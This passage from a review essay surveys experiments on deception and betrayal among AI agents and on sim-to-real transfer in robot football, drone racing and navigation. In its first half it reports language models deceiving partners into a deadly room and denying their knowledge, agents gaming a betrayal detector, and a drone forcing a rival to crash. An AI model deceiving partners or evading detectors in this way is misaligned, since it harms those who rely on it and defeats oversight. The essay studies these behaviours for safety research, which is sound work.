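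The dispute is partly about what honesty requires. Cicero checked whether each message fitted its current plan, but it could later change the plan and break a promise. It also filtered out messages that would reveal an attack, which left the victim with a false picture. An agent can therefore pass a test of whether each statement is honest and still be an unreliable ally. Meta also pointed out that it had trained Cicero's models only to play Diplomacy. This makes Cicero less worrying as a product, but it also makes its betrayals weaker evidence about how other AI systems would behave.

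### A plan to teach agents what betrayal is

Betrayal was a by-product of Cicero's attempts to win. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed studying betrayal directly in XLand, a three-dimensional world in which DeepMind could generate many competitive and cooperative games. Agents would first learn to communicate and cooperate, then to mislead and betray one another. Researchers would use these cases to define betrayal and train agents to avoid it.

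Armstrong distinguished open betrayal, which the victim notices, from hidden betrayal, which the victim doesn't. An agent may avoid open betrayal only because it fears retaliation, as Ann does when p is high. Avoiding hidden betrayal is closer to a virtue, since the agent has no retaliation to fear. He also wanted to make some agents much more powerful and knowledgeable than others and see how their behaviour changed, which would help show how an agent treats partners it no longer needs.

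One commenter on the proposal gave the example of a simple XLand game in which two players fight over a cube that each wants to carry to a different zone. If the players learn to betray each other, researchers can change the physics, the rewards or the learning algorithm. The commenter thought no solution would impress machine learning researchers, because they would see changing the physics or the rewards as cheating and changing the algorithm as deliberate damage.

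The commenter preferred to experiment with the rules and rewards. If a quick win earned more than a slow one, a weaker player could threaten to waste a stronger player's time, and the two might learn to take turns. Researchers could study this with two agents on a barren planet, one making paperclips and the other staples. Game theory might already contain the answer, in which case a few hours of reading would save months of work in XLand.

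The objection is strong against XLand, because Armstrong's definition of betrayal doesn't depend on how objects move, but it is weaker against running experiments at all. The calculation for Ann and Ben shows when betrayal benefits an agent, but it can't show whether a learning agent will discover betrayal, or whether anyone can write a detector that recognises it. Game theory has since become a common tool in alignment research, although much of that work concerns a different problem. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use in adapting language models to human preferences, for example by treating training as a contest between two policies.

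The project that grew out of Armstrong's proposal did use a simpler world. *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) gives each agent its own small gridworld containing food. Each agent can see every grid except its own, so it depends on the other agents' messages to find food. An agent that fails to eat becomes hungry, and hunger garbles the messages it sends.

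Alice is tempted to mislead Bob because the game scatters uneaten food among the grids at random in each new round. If she sends him to an empty square, the food he missed may turn up in her grid next time. But if she starves him too often, his directions become useless to her, so his hunger has the same effect as retaliation even if he never suspects anything.

Pittaras trained Alice for 100,000 steps on grids of five squares, with a Bob who always told the truth. A message counted as betrayal if the square it most strongly indicated had no food. Alice betrayed Bob more often as training went on. This increase is better evidence that Alice learned to betray than the betrayals themselves, because an untrained agent also sends others to empty squares by mistake. Alice earned more than Bob, but that doesn't show how much she would have earned by being honest.

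Detecting betrayal was harder. Pittaras recorded 500 episodes and trained a small neural network on 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as their hunger, rewards and messages. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of betrayals it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 68 percent, compared with 49 percent for a guessing baseline. The detector was trained and tested on the same Alice, so it might do worse with an agent that betrays in a different way.

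When Pittaras used the detector to penalise betrayal during training, the agents appeared to game it, bringing their betrayal scores close to zero without becoming reliably honest. The points in CoastRunners could be gamed in the same way. The negative result is useful because a penalty for betrayal that fails in a world with five squares and no physics is unlikely to work in one with bodies and ramps.

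*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) also favours small worlds, because extra complexity makes it harder to tell why an agent failed. In its sharing test, two agents need the same square of food, which never runs out but feeds only one at a time. An agent earns a cooperation point whenever it lets the other eat. Unlike Melting Pot's main score, these points show which agent was greedy. However, like the final choice in Cannell's simbox, the test covers only a kind of generosity that the designers defined in advance.

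### Language models that keep secrets

Pittaras had to train an agent to send misleading messages. Language models can already do this, so researchers only need to give them a reason to mislead. In Four Bridges, by Casey and colleagues, four models choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". One model is secretly told which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. A model alone in a food room scores 2, two models sharing one score 1 each, and models in a larger group score 0. A model that enters the death room loses a point.

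If everyone knows which room to avoid, the best the group can do is for two models to eat alone and two to share, which gives scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1. If one model enters the death room, the other three can each have a food room to themselves, and the scores are 2, 2, 2 and −1. With an equal chance at each place in the honest arrangement, a model would average 1.5 points, so the informed model gains half a point by sacrificing another, and the victim loses two and a half.

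Casey and colleagues tested eight leading models from 2026 in 392 games and never told them to deceive. The informed model acted deceptively in 73 percent of games, with rates ranging from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet while another model walks into danger, which is mostly what Grok did. The two Claude models usually went further and suggested the death room to another model. Only one game was classified as involving false statements about a room or about what the model knew.

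The deception gained the models very little. The informed model got a food room to itself in 91 percent of games, and it made little difference whether it was honest or deceptive, partly because the others often doubted honest warnings. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar result in 1,100 games of Among Us, where hidden impostors try to kill their crewmates without being voted out. The impostors mostly gave evasive answers rather than outright lies. They were more evasive under social pressure, but evasion rarely helped them win.

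The informed model's behavior depended heavily on what its partners knew. When Casey and colleagues told all four models in a game that one of them knew the death room, leaving the rooms and points unchanged, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and in GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 90 percent to zero. But the number of games with false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed model denied having the information when asked. A safety test with only the original partners would have shown a lot of silence and almost no lying, while one with the better-informed partners would have shown more honesty from most models and many more lies from Grok.

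### Whether detectors and honesty training carry over

A detector built in one setting is much more valuable if it works in another. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained simple detectors, called probes, on the internal activity of the language model Phi-4. One probe's training data came from instructions to act honestly or dishonestly, with no game involved. When applied to the game Among Us, that probe had an AUROC of 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random deceptive case a higher score than a random honest one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

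The probes did transfer from one artificial setting to another, but they may have detected the impostor role rather than deception. The two coincide closely in these games, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might be picking up words associated with the role. The probes also failed on a set of plain factual errors, which the researchers suggest is because a model repeating a false answer isn't trying to deceive anyone. If so, the failure is reassuring, since a lie detector shouldn't react to honest mistakes.

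Evidence from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, is less favourable. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that one feature, about promoting honesty, separated impostors from crewmates well. But *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of a game about hidden team loyalties, found that models lied in ways such features missed. Its models had been told to play ruthlessly, so the result concerns lies told on request. Even so, one good feature in one game is weak evidence for a general detector.

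*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes a better use of games, in which two equally skilled liars play a game where lying helps and researchers give one of them the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The paper also warns that a detector could learn a quirk of the game that accompanies lying, and recommends trying it on variations and related games. Testing across games would be more demanding than measuring accuracy in one, because a detector that only recognised impostors by their instructions would be little help in a game without impostors.

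Casey and colleagues tested whether two methods for making models more honest, both developed outside Four Bridges, would also work in it. They used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, which had acted deceptively in 86 percent of games. Steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it runs, reduced deception to zero at the strongest setting. Training the model to stay honest while its inputs are disturbed reduced deception to 6 percent.

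The steered model's partners never entered the death room. With the trained model, at least one partner still did in 22 percent of games, because the model's warnings were short and the others sometimes didn't believe them. Honesty also had a downside for the informed model, which had a food room to itself in 80 percent of games before either change, but in only 27 percent under the strongest steering and 37 percent after training. Casey and colleagues could not fully rule out that the methods had made the model less capable, but in-game checks found no sign of it. One member of the team had helped develop both methods, so a replication by another team would be useful. Still, the result is among the best evidence that a model's conduct can carry over to an unfamiliar game.

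### Simulated partners and stakes made of points

These experiments are informative in large part because most of the partners were programs. Casey and colleagues could change one sentence about what the partners knew, repeat 392 games and be fairly sure what caused the difference. They couldn't have done this with real colleagues, who remember past arguments. But a background population of programs has only the habits that its designers trained or its models already had, and simulated people can differ from real ones in ways that change a test's result. Cicero played against people, so its record is better evidence of how humans respond to such an agent, though only in negotiations about armies.

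Using points as stakes is a further problem. Casey and colleagues told the informed model that the death room was permanently fatal, but only Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour much, with its deception rate falling from 100 to 76 percent. The models may have given little weight to their partners' deaths, or they may have treated the deaths as fictional. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for a model that handles real people's medicines.

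Four Bridges instructs every model to maximise its score and tells the informed one that its knowledge is secret, so silence is a sensible way to play. Casey and colleagues expect the behaviour to matter outside the game, since deployed agents also have goals and private information. That is plausible, but agents sometimes should withhold information. An agent buying a house, for example, should not reveal the most its client would pay. A more realistic test would need to include both secrets the model should keep and dangers it should mention.

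The game also ends after one vote, which makes p zero. A model that deceives here might behave well with a partner it expected to meet again, and a model that is honest in a long partnership might only be protecting its reputation. Casey and colleagues list repetition among the changes that could alter their results.

Physics matters little in most of these experiments. Four Bridges runs inside Minecraft, but the models only talk and choose rooms, so a text version would pose the same dilemma. Bodies matter more when agents deceive through their actions. *Lies We Can See* (2026) rebuilds Among Us in Minecraft for models that see images, walk around, complete tasks and attack one another. An impostor can mislead a witness by where it goes as well as by what it says at a meeting, and a detector that reads only the conversation could miss the deceptive movement.

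No experiment in this section has yet followed an agent after it stopped needing its partners. Diplomacy and Among Us end with a winner, and Pittaras's game stops when the food runs out. Armstrong's idea of making one agent far stronger would fit a repeated version of Four Bridges without new physics. The designers could let one model permanently secure a food room, then continue the game and see whether it still warned the others.

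## Experiments that move trained behaviour onto real machines

Robots offer the most direct test of whether behaviour learned in a game world carries over to the physical one. Researchers train a policy in simulation, where it can fail repeatedly without damaging hardware, then stop the training and copy the policy onto the robot. The robot's sensors replace the simulator as the source of observations, and its motors carry out the policy's actions. Roboticists call this zero-shot transfer because the policy gets no practice on the real machine.

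A policy seldom drives the motors directly. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025), each four-legged robot has a policy that chooses target joint positions 50 times a second. A simpler controller moves the joints towards those targets 200 times a second. The simulator has to model both this controller and the robot's body, because the policy learns to rely on them.

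### A replica of Rocket League

This experiment can be done cheaply without a robot, by using a video game in place of the real world. Pleines, Ramthun and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Verge of Solving Rocket League using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Rocket League is a video game in which teams of three cars play football. Training in it is very slow because it runs only in real time, at 120 steps a second. The researchers built a replica in the Unity engine that ran at about 950 steps a second, trained agents there, and then ran them in the original game.

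Pleines and colleagues rebuilt the game's physics from published notes on how its cars accelerate, jump and bounce, and corrected some values by comparing their replica with the game. For example, the notes gave a top rotation speed of 5.5 radians per second for one kind of roll, but the replica's roll matched the game's better at 7.3. They then fed the same sequences of commands to both programs. A bouncing ball followed almost the same path in each. Shots differed most, because a slight difference in the car's speed changes where it hits the ball, and the error then grows.

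The agents learned to play as goalkeeper, earning a point for each save, or as striker, earning a point for each goal. In the real game, the goalkeeper saved nearly every shot and the striker scored about 75 percent of the time. Pleines and colleagues then trained new agents in replicas that lacked one or all of the added pieces of physics. The goalkeeper still saved nearly every shot in the real game, even after training without any of the added physics, but the striker failed badly if any one piece was missing.

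Pleines and colleagues explain that a goalkeeper only has to hit the ball, while a striker has to hit it accurately. So two skills in the same game can need very different degrees of fidelity. The same probably applies to safety tests, since blocking somebody's way needs only crude physics, but helping them out of a chair needs more accurate physics.

The agents played alone and knew the exact position of everything that mattered. Pleines and colleagues had not thoroughly tested how cars collide in the replica, so these results don't extend to a full match.

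### Training for a range of worlds

Pleines and colleagues could repeatedly compare their replica with the original because the original was also a program. A real floor has no settings to look up, and a spilled drink can change its friction. Domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's settings during training, is meant to cope with such unknown and changing conditions.

Let ξ stand for all the settings of a simulator, such as the floor's friction and the robot's weight, and let J(π, ξ) be the total reward that policy π can expect under those settings. Ordinary training looks for the policy that does best under the designers' single guess, ξ₀. With domain randomisation, the designers choose a range of plausible settings and draw a new ξ from it for each episode. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over that range:

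maximise E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

Randomising training conditions too much can make a policy too cautious to do its job well. Suppose a robot can kick a ball hard or gently. The hard kick succeeds 95 percent of the time on a floor with medium friction but only 40 percent of the time on a slippery or sticky one. The gentle kick succeeds 75 percent of the time on all three. A robot trained only on the medium floor learns the hard kick. If it trains equally on all three floors, the hard kick averages about 58 percent, so the robot learns the gentle one. On a slippery real floor, the gentle kick raises its success rate from 40 to 75 percent, but on a medium floor the rate falls from 95 to 75 percent.

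A policy can partly avoid this drawback if it can identify which floor it is on. The robots built by Su and colleagues use their last 25 sets of observations to estimate hidden quantities, such as friction and motor stiffness. The simulator provides the true values during training. A robot with these estimates could kick hard on floors that allow it.

Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, show how many properties of a simulation can be varied. They randomised the stiffness, damping and friction of a humanoid robot's joints, the masses of its parts, its centre of mass, and the weight and friction of the ball. They also pushed the simulated robot and nudged the ball every four seconds so the robot would learn to recover from a missed kick.

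They treated sensing in the same way. The simulated camera gave the ball's position only about ten times a second, with larger errors when the ball moved quickly across its view and no position when the ball was out of sight. Learning under these conditions from the start is hard, so they first trained a "teacher" policy that was given the exact positions. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using the unreliable observations, and trained further on its own. On the real robot, the student succeeded in 66.7 percent of attempts, averaged over five arrangements of ball and goal.

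Randomisation does not guarantee transfer. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, Spraggett (2023) trained a small humanoid to kick at 1.3 metres per second in simulation, compared with 0.3 for the robot's previous method. The new kick hit its target in nine out of ten attempts, up from four, though the robot fell over in two. Spraggett then retrained the policies with random noise in every simulation setting and sensor reading, but they did not transfer to the real world.

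*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) identifies a more specific cause of trouble. The measured rate at which a real ball slowed as it rolled fell within the range used in training, but the real ball left the robot's foot faster than the simulated one. The simulated ball was rigid, while a real, inflated ball squashes when kicked, which changes how long the foot touches it and how much force it receives. Varying a rigid ball's weight and friction doesn't make it squash. Randomisation can cover a wrong value for something in the simulator but, like Kalai's many simulated worlds, it is much less help with something the simulator leaves out.

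### Football on real legs

A 2024 DeepMind paper describes two small humanoid robots that played one-against-one football in the real world, using policies learned through self-play in simulation. Su and colleagues cite this work among the studies confirming that learned movements can beat hand-tuned ones in robot football. A motion-capture system with cameras around the pitch tracked everything, so the robots did not have to find the ball themselves. A later version used the robots' own vision.

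Su and colleagues moved from one-on-one play to teamwork, with two attackers against one defender. They first trained separate skills for walking, dribbling and kicking. Another policy then learned to choose, five times a second, one of these skills and one of eight directions. Attackers and defenders took turns to train, each against a collection of the other side's earlier policies, and the reward had no term for passing.

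The skills greatly improved the win rate. Against a stationary opponent in simulation, the two-level policy won 98.3 percent of games, while a policy that controlled the joints directly won 37.5 percent. The simulated humanoid footballers had also needed drills before they learned much from self-play.

On a real pitch of ten metres by eight, the robots found the ball with their own laser scanners and shared only their positions. Two attackers passed the ball to get past a defender that always chased the ball, then scored. In another game, a robot passed to a human teammate, who scored. These are individual examples, and Su and colleagues give no win rates for the real robots. In simulation, the attackers won 89.2 percent of games against a ball-chasing defender when they started from their usual positions. That fell to 68.9 percent when they started from a wider area, so the policy was sensitive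 to changes much smaller than switching to a new partner.

In a simulated one-against-one game, the attacker learned to bounce the ball off a wall into the goal, and it did the same on the real pitch. This strategy was unplanned, like box-riding in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, but box-riding doesn't work with real objects.

The strongest robot football teams still don't learn their teamwork. B-Human, a team from Bremen, won every football event it entered in 2026 and played in the first match between two teams of eleven humanoid robots. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues explain in *B-Human '26* (2026) that the robots learned to walk, kick and get up by reinforcement learning, while people designed the formations, the choice of tactics and the rules for passing. As recently as 2023, Spraggett wrote that no team in RoboCup's humanoid league had successfully applied reinforcement learning to such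 movements on a physical robot.

### Drone racing with and without an opponent

Drone racing has provided a more controlled test of competition on real machines. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained policies to race small drones through gates. They compared four kinds of training, in which the drone trained either alone or with an opponent and its reward was either dense (given at almost every moment) or sparse (given only at particular events).

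The dense reward paid for progress towards the next gate. If d(t) is the distance to the centre of that gate at time t, the drone earned

d(t − 1) − d(t)

at each step. With an opponent, it also earned reward for gaining ground on the other drone when the two were fairly close.

The sparse reward gave 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It therefore provided slightly more feedback than a reward for winning alone, since even the loser scored points at each gate. There were small penalties for crashing, touching things and commanding fast rotations, but no reward for speed, overtaking or blocking.

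Each policy observed its drone's speed and orientation and the corners of the next two gates, and it chose the drone's thrust and rate of rotation. Policies trained with an opponent also observed the opponent's position and speed. When two drones trained together, each had its own policy, and the researchers kept the one that had earned more reward.

The drones flew on two tracks. The smaller was a figure of eight, five metres by five, with five gates, one of which the drones passed twice per lap. The larger "complex" track was eight metres by seven and had six gates, including one that required a steep dive and reversal. Both tracks also had versions with obstacles, which forced the drones to fly away from the next gate before they could reach it. The drones had to learn where the obstacles were because they couldn't see them.

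Policies that trained alone gave these results over 50 simulated runs of three laps:

| Track | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% finished, 4.76 seconds a lap | 100% finished, 5.29 seconds a lap |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | none finished | 98% finished, 5.72 seconds a lap |
| Complex | 98% finished, 5.68 seconds a lap | 94% finished, 6.42 seconds a lap |
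| Complex with obstacles | none finished | none finished |

With the dense reward, drones flew faster on open tracks and failed completely on the others. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that this reward discourages a drone from moving away from the gate. It does penalise each move away, but the drone regains what it lost when it returns. A drone that starts three metres from a gate and flies straight to it earns 3. If it first retreats to four metres, it loses 1 and then earns 4, for the same total. Between gates, this is the harmless, potential-based kind of shaping that CoastRunners lacked. The problem is probably in learning, because the drone has to accept a loss before it finds out that the detour is worthwhile, and later rewards count for less.

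The policy trained with the sparse reward and an opponent won 91 percent of its simulated races on average against the other three kinds of policy, with 50 races for each pairing on each track. It beat the policy trained alone with the dense reward in all 50 races on the open figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the open complex track. It could also race on the complex track with obstacles, where the policy trained alone with the sparse reward never finished. Those two policies differed mainly in whether they had trained with an opponent, so this is good evidence that competition helped, although the policy trained with an opponent was also the better of two such policies.

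Adding an opponent didn't help agents trained with the dense reward. They often lost more races than agents trained with the dense reward alone, and they still failed on tracks with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the two dense rewards were hard to balance.

### Did the opponent improve transfer?

The researchers then tested two policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. The solo policy had been trained alone with the dense reward, and the competitive policy had been trained against an opponent with the sparse reward. The solo policy's average speed differed by 0.76 metres per second between simulation and reality, and the competitive policy's by 0.43. The competitive policy also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the real figure of eight with obstacles. On the real complex track, it won two of three races against the solo policy, and the other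 ended in a draw after a collision.

Competition could plausibly help a drone's skills transfer from simulation to the real world. A drone that trains alone soon flies much the same path on every lap. An opponent gets in its way, forces it wide and makes it recover from awkward positions. The drone may need the same skills when a real motor responds a little differently from a simulated one. Pasumarti and colleagues relate the improvement to adversarial domain randomisation, which trains an agent on variations chosen to be difficult for it, but they leave the analysis for later work.

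The experiment doesn't establish that competition was responsible, because the two policies differed in both reward and opponent. The sparse reward might have improved transfer even without an opponent. Separating the two effects would require comparing simulated and real speeds for all four policies. The researchers flew all four on the real figure of eight but reported that comparison for only two. The policy trained with an opponent and a dense reward transferred badly, so an opponent is not enough by itself.

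The most successful policy in simulation unexpectedly drew all three of its real races against that badly transferred policy, crashing twice when it had a clear lead and once at the start. It had learned to race a competent opponent and had little experience of an erratic one. These draws left its average win rate on the real figure of eight no better than that of the policy trained alone with the dense reward, although it beat that policy in their direct races.

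Three races per pairing is very few, since even an evenly matched drone would win all three one time in eight. The setting also helped the drones, because a system of 25 cameras gave each one its own position and its opponent's about 100 times a second. The study therefore provides little evidence about vehicles that have to find one another with their own sensors, or about races with more than two competitors.

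### Craft robots and the timing gap

Teams of robots can fail for a reason that rarely arises when a robot works alone. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small wheeled robots, built at the Chinese company Tencent, that rearrange their surroundings somewhat like Minecraft players. A robot can drive under a hollow block, lift it and carry it elsewhere. It can also move and unfold a ramp, which lets robots reach a second floor.

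In the cooperative task, the robots arrange blocks and ramps to form the letters TPX. In the competitive task, two teams each try to build a two-floor structure, but there is one block too few for both to finish. The robots earn rewards for completing the building and, in the cooperative task, for each correctly placed piece.

To make training fast, Zhao and colleagues used a simple simulator in which every robot chose one of eleven actions, such as moving forward or lifting an object. The simulator carried out all the choices at once before the robots chose again. The policy learned the strategy, while hand-written rules blocked impossible or unhelpful actions, for example by making a robot turn round before it backed into a ramp.

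Real robots finish their actions at different times. Moving forward by one block might take a second from a standing start but less if the robot is already moving, and a route with turns takes longer than a straight one. Each robot finishes its current action before starting another. For example, one robot may need to put down a block just before another arrives to build on it. This works every time in the simple simulator. With real robots, if the first has had to turn twice on the way, the second arrives before the block is in place, a situation it may never have met in training.

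Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by moving the policies into a second simulator, which was too slow for training but closer to the real machines. Its robots move continuously and finish their actions at different times. On the cooperative task, policies from plain training succeeded about 97 percent of the time in the fast simulator and 47 percent in the more realistic one. On the competitive task, their success rate fell from 73 to 43 percent. The paper calls this difference a sim-to-real gap, although both environments are simulators. Continuous movement may also have caused part of the drop, so the figures don't measure the effect of timing alone.

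The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a form of domain randomisation that replaced 30 percent of the robots' actions with "stop", to imitate failed actions. For the second, they ran the trained robots in the more realistic simulator, recorded what happened, and used 15 moments from the recordings as starting points for more training in the fast simulator. The fast simulator still carried out all actions at once, but the robots now practised recovering from the problems that bad timing creates.

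| Training | Cooperative, fast simulator | Cooperative, realistic simulator | Competitive, fast simulator | Competitive, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.9% | 14 of 30 | 72.8% | 13 of 30 |
| Random stops | 90.0% | 15 of 30 | 73.3% | 14 of 30 |
| New starting points | 98.5% | 20 of 30 | 75.7% | 16 of 30 |
| Both | 99.4% | 23 of 30 | 72.1% | 20 of 30 |

Random stops alone added one success in 30 on each task, which could easily be luck. Using both remedies added nine on one task and seven on the other. Zhao and colleagues point out that randomisation becomes harder as robots are added, because designers have to vary the relations between robots as well as the properties of each. Random stops also create a different kind of disorder from the kind caused by a robot that is always late after turning, while the recorded situations contained the disorder that the robots actually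 caused.

However, the new starting points came from the same simulator used for the test. The improvement shows that the robots adapted to that simulator, and they might improve less in a setting that supplied none of the starting points. The method also lets researchers collect starting points from real robots, which would make a stronger test. For the competitive task, "success" counts wins by either team, so it measures how often a team finished a building, not how well either team competed.

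There is much less evidence from real robots. Zhao and colleagues say that policies had a relatively low success rate on the robots before the second remedy, but they give no figures for before or after. They observed one strategy in both simulators and on the real robots, in which a robot entered the other team's area and raised a block to stop that team from finishing. They also describe a robot taking a block from the other team's structure and using it to complete its own.

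### Why partners are harder to replace than rivals

A racing drone needs nothing from its rival, so if the rival arrives half a second late, the drone sees it in a different place and flies round it, as it has done thousands of times in training. But when a craft robot is waiting for its partner to bring a block, the same delay may ruin the plan. This may be why training against an opponent can make a policy sturdier, while teamwork creates its own gap between simulation and reality even if the simulator gets each robot's movements right.

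The contrast is not clear-cut, because the craft robots also did much worse in the more realistic simulator on the competitive task, where they had opponents. They had to cooperate within their teams, and each robot committed to a whole action before it could react, whereas the drones could correct their course many times a second. Making decisions more often might therefore reduce the timing gap, but it would make long plans harder to learn.

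Another approach varies the partners during training as well as the physics. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, trained robots to chase targets that moved twice as fast as they did, so a pursuer could rarely succeed alone. Their method keeps adding partners to a pool and more often selects those that cooperate badly. With unfamiliar partners, the trained robots succeeded in 82 percent of tests, while two methods that trained fixed teams succeeded in at most 40 percent. When the obstacles were also in unfamiliar places, the robots' success rate fell to 44 percent and the other methods nearly matched it.

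Li and colleagues also ran the policies on real drones and four-legged robots without further training, but they don't say that any of these percentages come from the real machines. Motion capture tracked all the robots, and one central computer sent them their commands. This is the strongest evidence so far that learned cooperation with unfamiliar teammates can run on different kinds of real robot. But this setup removed much of the uncertainty about where each robot was, and that uncertainty is a large part of what makes teamwork hard.

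B-Human's robots have no central computer, so their designers wrote rules for coping with late information. Each robot works out positions for the whole team from the locations that players last broadcast, including its own, even when it knows it has moved since. The resulting positions are slightly out of date, but every robot gets the same ones unless a message is lost. When robots have different estimates of where the ball is, the rules err towards sending two players after it rather than none.

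A task can also be arranged so that timing matters less. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid trained on simulated demonstrations had to carry a bottle to a target after its partner put it down. The robot started only once the bottle was in place, so it could tolerate a slow partner. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts in simulation with a simulated partner, and in seven of ten in reality, where a person varied the time and place of the handover. With ten attempts each, the difference could be chance. It could also come from either the real robot or the human partner, since both were introduced together.

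### Skill at whose expense?

All these studies measure how well robots perform a task, but a more skilful robot may treat others worse. In one real race, a drone with a narrow lead flew wide as it entered a gate. This forced its opponent to the outside, and the opponent hit the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues rightly present this as an example of the strategic behaviour that competition produces. But the reward penalised a drone only for its own crashes, so a drone could remove a competitor without penalty by causing it to crash.

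An unplanned, harmful tactic appeared under competitive pressure and worked on a physical machine, which matters for safety almost regardless of whether the drone "meant" to cause the crash. The craft robots' blocking strategy is a less harmful example. Both make it harder to dismiss aggressive behaviour in simulation as confined to games, but neither shows how often it will carry over to real machines.

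The choice of score can hide risky behaviour or even reward it. In simulated tests with four-legged robots in unfamiliar layouts, Li and colleagues' method had a collision rate of 33.0 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for a rival method that caught fewer targets. They judge their method better overall, which is reasonable for a chase in an empty arena, but many people would choose the slower robot for a hospital corridor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes accept a greater risk of collision to catch a target faster.

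Some of the good behaviour in these experiments also came from the designers rather than from learning. Su and colleagues added a rule, both in training and on the real pitch, that predicts where a robot will walk and stops it from walking into another robot. We could therefore infer little from a low number of collisions about what the policy had learned.

Researchers could use much of the same equipment to study conduct. They could keep a separate count of the crashes a racing drone causes for others, as TanksWorld does for destroyed bystanders, and compare the rate in simulation with the rate on real drones. They could then penalise those crashes and test whether the learned restraint transfers as well as the flying does.

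## Studies that compare simulated scores with real ones

The robot experiments tested whether a trained skill still works on a real machine. A developer choosing among several agents needs to know whether an agent that beats another in simulation will also beat it in reality.

To find out, researchers usually test the same agents in both places and calculate a correlation. Let x_i be agent i's simulated score and y_i its real score, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all the agents. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

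r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)² ]

The Pearson correlation coefficient equals 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line.

Suppose four robots have to cross a cluttered room, and a fault in the simulator lets them squeeze through gaps that are too narrow. Only robot D has learned to use the gaps.

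| Robot | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Simulation after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| D | 90% | 20% | 30% |

Robot D ranks first in simulation and last in reality. The numerator of r is −400 and the two sums of squares in the denominator are 500 and 1,400, so r is about −0.48. Without D, r would be exactly 1. Fixing the fault also raises r to 1, although the simulator still overrates every robot by ten points.

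Robotics researchers often add a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each robot, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest real difference in success between it and any of them. They then average these differences across all the robots. Here the differences are 50, 40, 30 and 50 points, which average 42.5. After the repair, the average is zero.

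### Robots that slid along the walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result in Habitat, a simulator built from 3D scans of real buildings. Habitat had just hosted a public contest in which agents had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. Nobody knew whether the winning agents would also do best on a real robot.

The researchers set up three arrangements of cardboard boxes in a laboratory room and scanned each one into Habitat. Nine agents then followed the same five routes through each arrangement, three times in simulation and three times on a small wheeled robot. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

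Under the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short routes, had a correlation of 0.603, but in 9 of the 36 possible pairs of agents, the one that scored higher in simulation scored lower in reality.

Much of the trouble came from how the Habitat simulator handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched something. Many video games let characters slide this way because it makes them easier for people to steer. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line between its endpoints, even if that line ran through a wall, so some agents' paths scored better than the best possible route.

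Allowing sliding in the simulator inflated two agents' scores and reversed their ranking. With sliding allowed, an agent that used an ordinary camera scored 0.69 on the route-length measure and an agent with a depth sensor scored 0.64. On the real robot, the camera agent scored 0.44 and the depth agent 0.59. With sliding switched off, the simulator gave 0.42 and 0.58, close to the real scores. Neither agent had trained with sliding allowed, so a simulator fault can distort a test even if the agents never had a chance to learn to exploit it.

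Switching off sliding raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for the route-length score from 0.603 to 0.875. The number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five. The agents' images still came from the same scans, so this is good evidence that one relevant physical detail can matter more than realistic appearance.

The lesson has limits, because the quality of the scan also mattered. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5 percent of the small triangles that make up the scanned surfaces, the correlation fell by 23 percent. They also tried adding a model of the robot's imprecise movements, which should have made the simulation more realistic, but the correlation was highest without it. They suspect that the model didn't match their conditions.

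The correlation of 0.844 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine agents and the same room, and did not then test new agents in another room. Nine agents is also a very small sample, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97 by the usual approximation.

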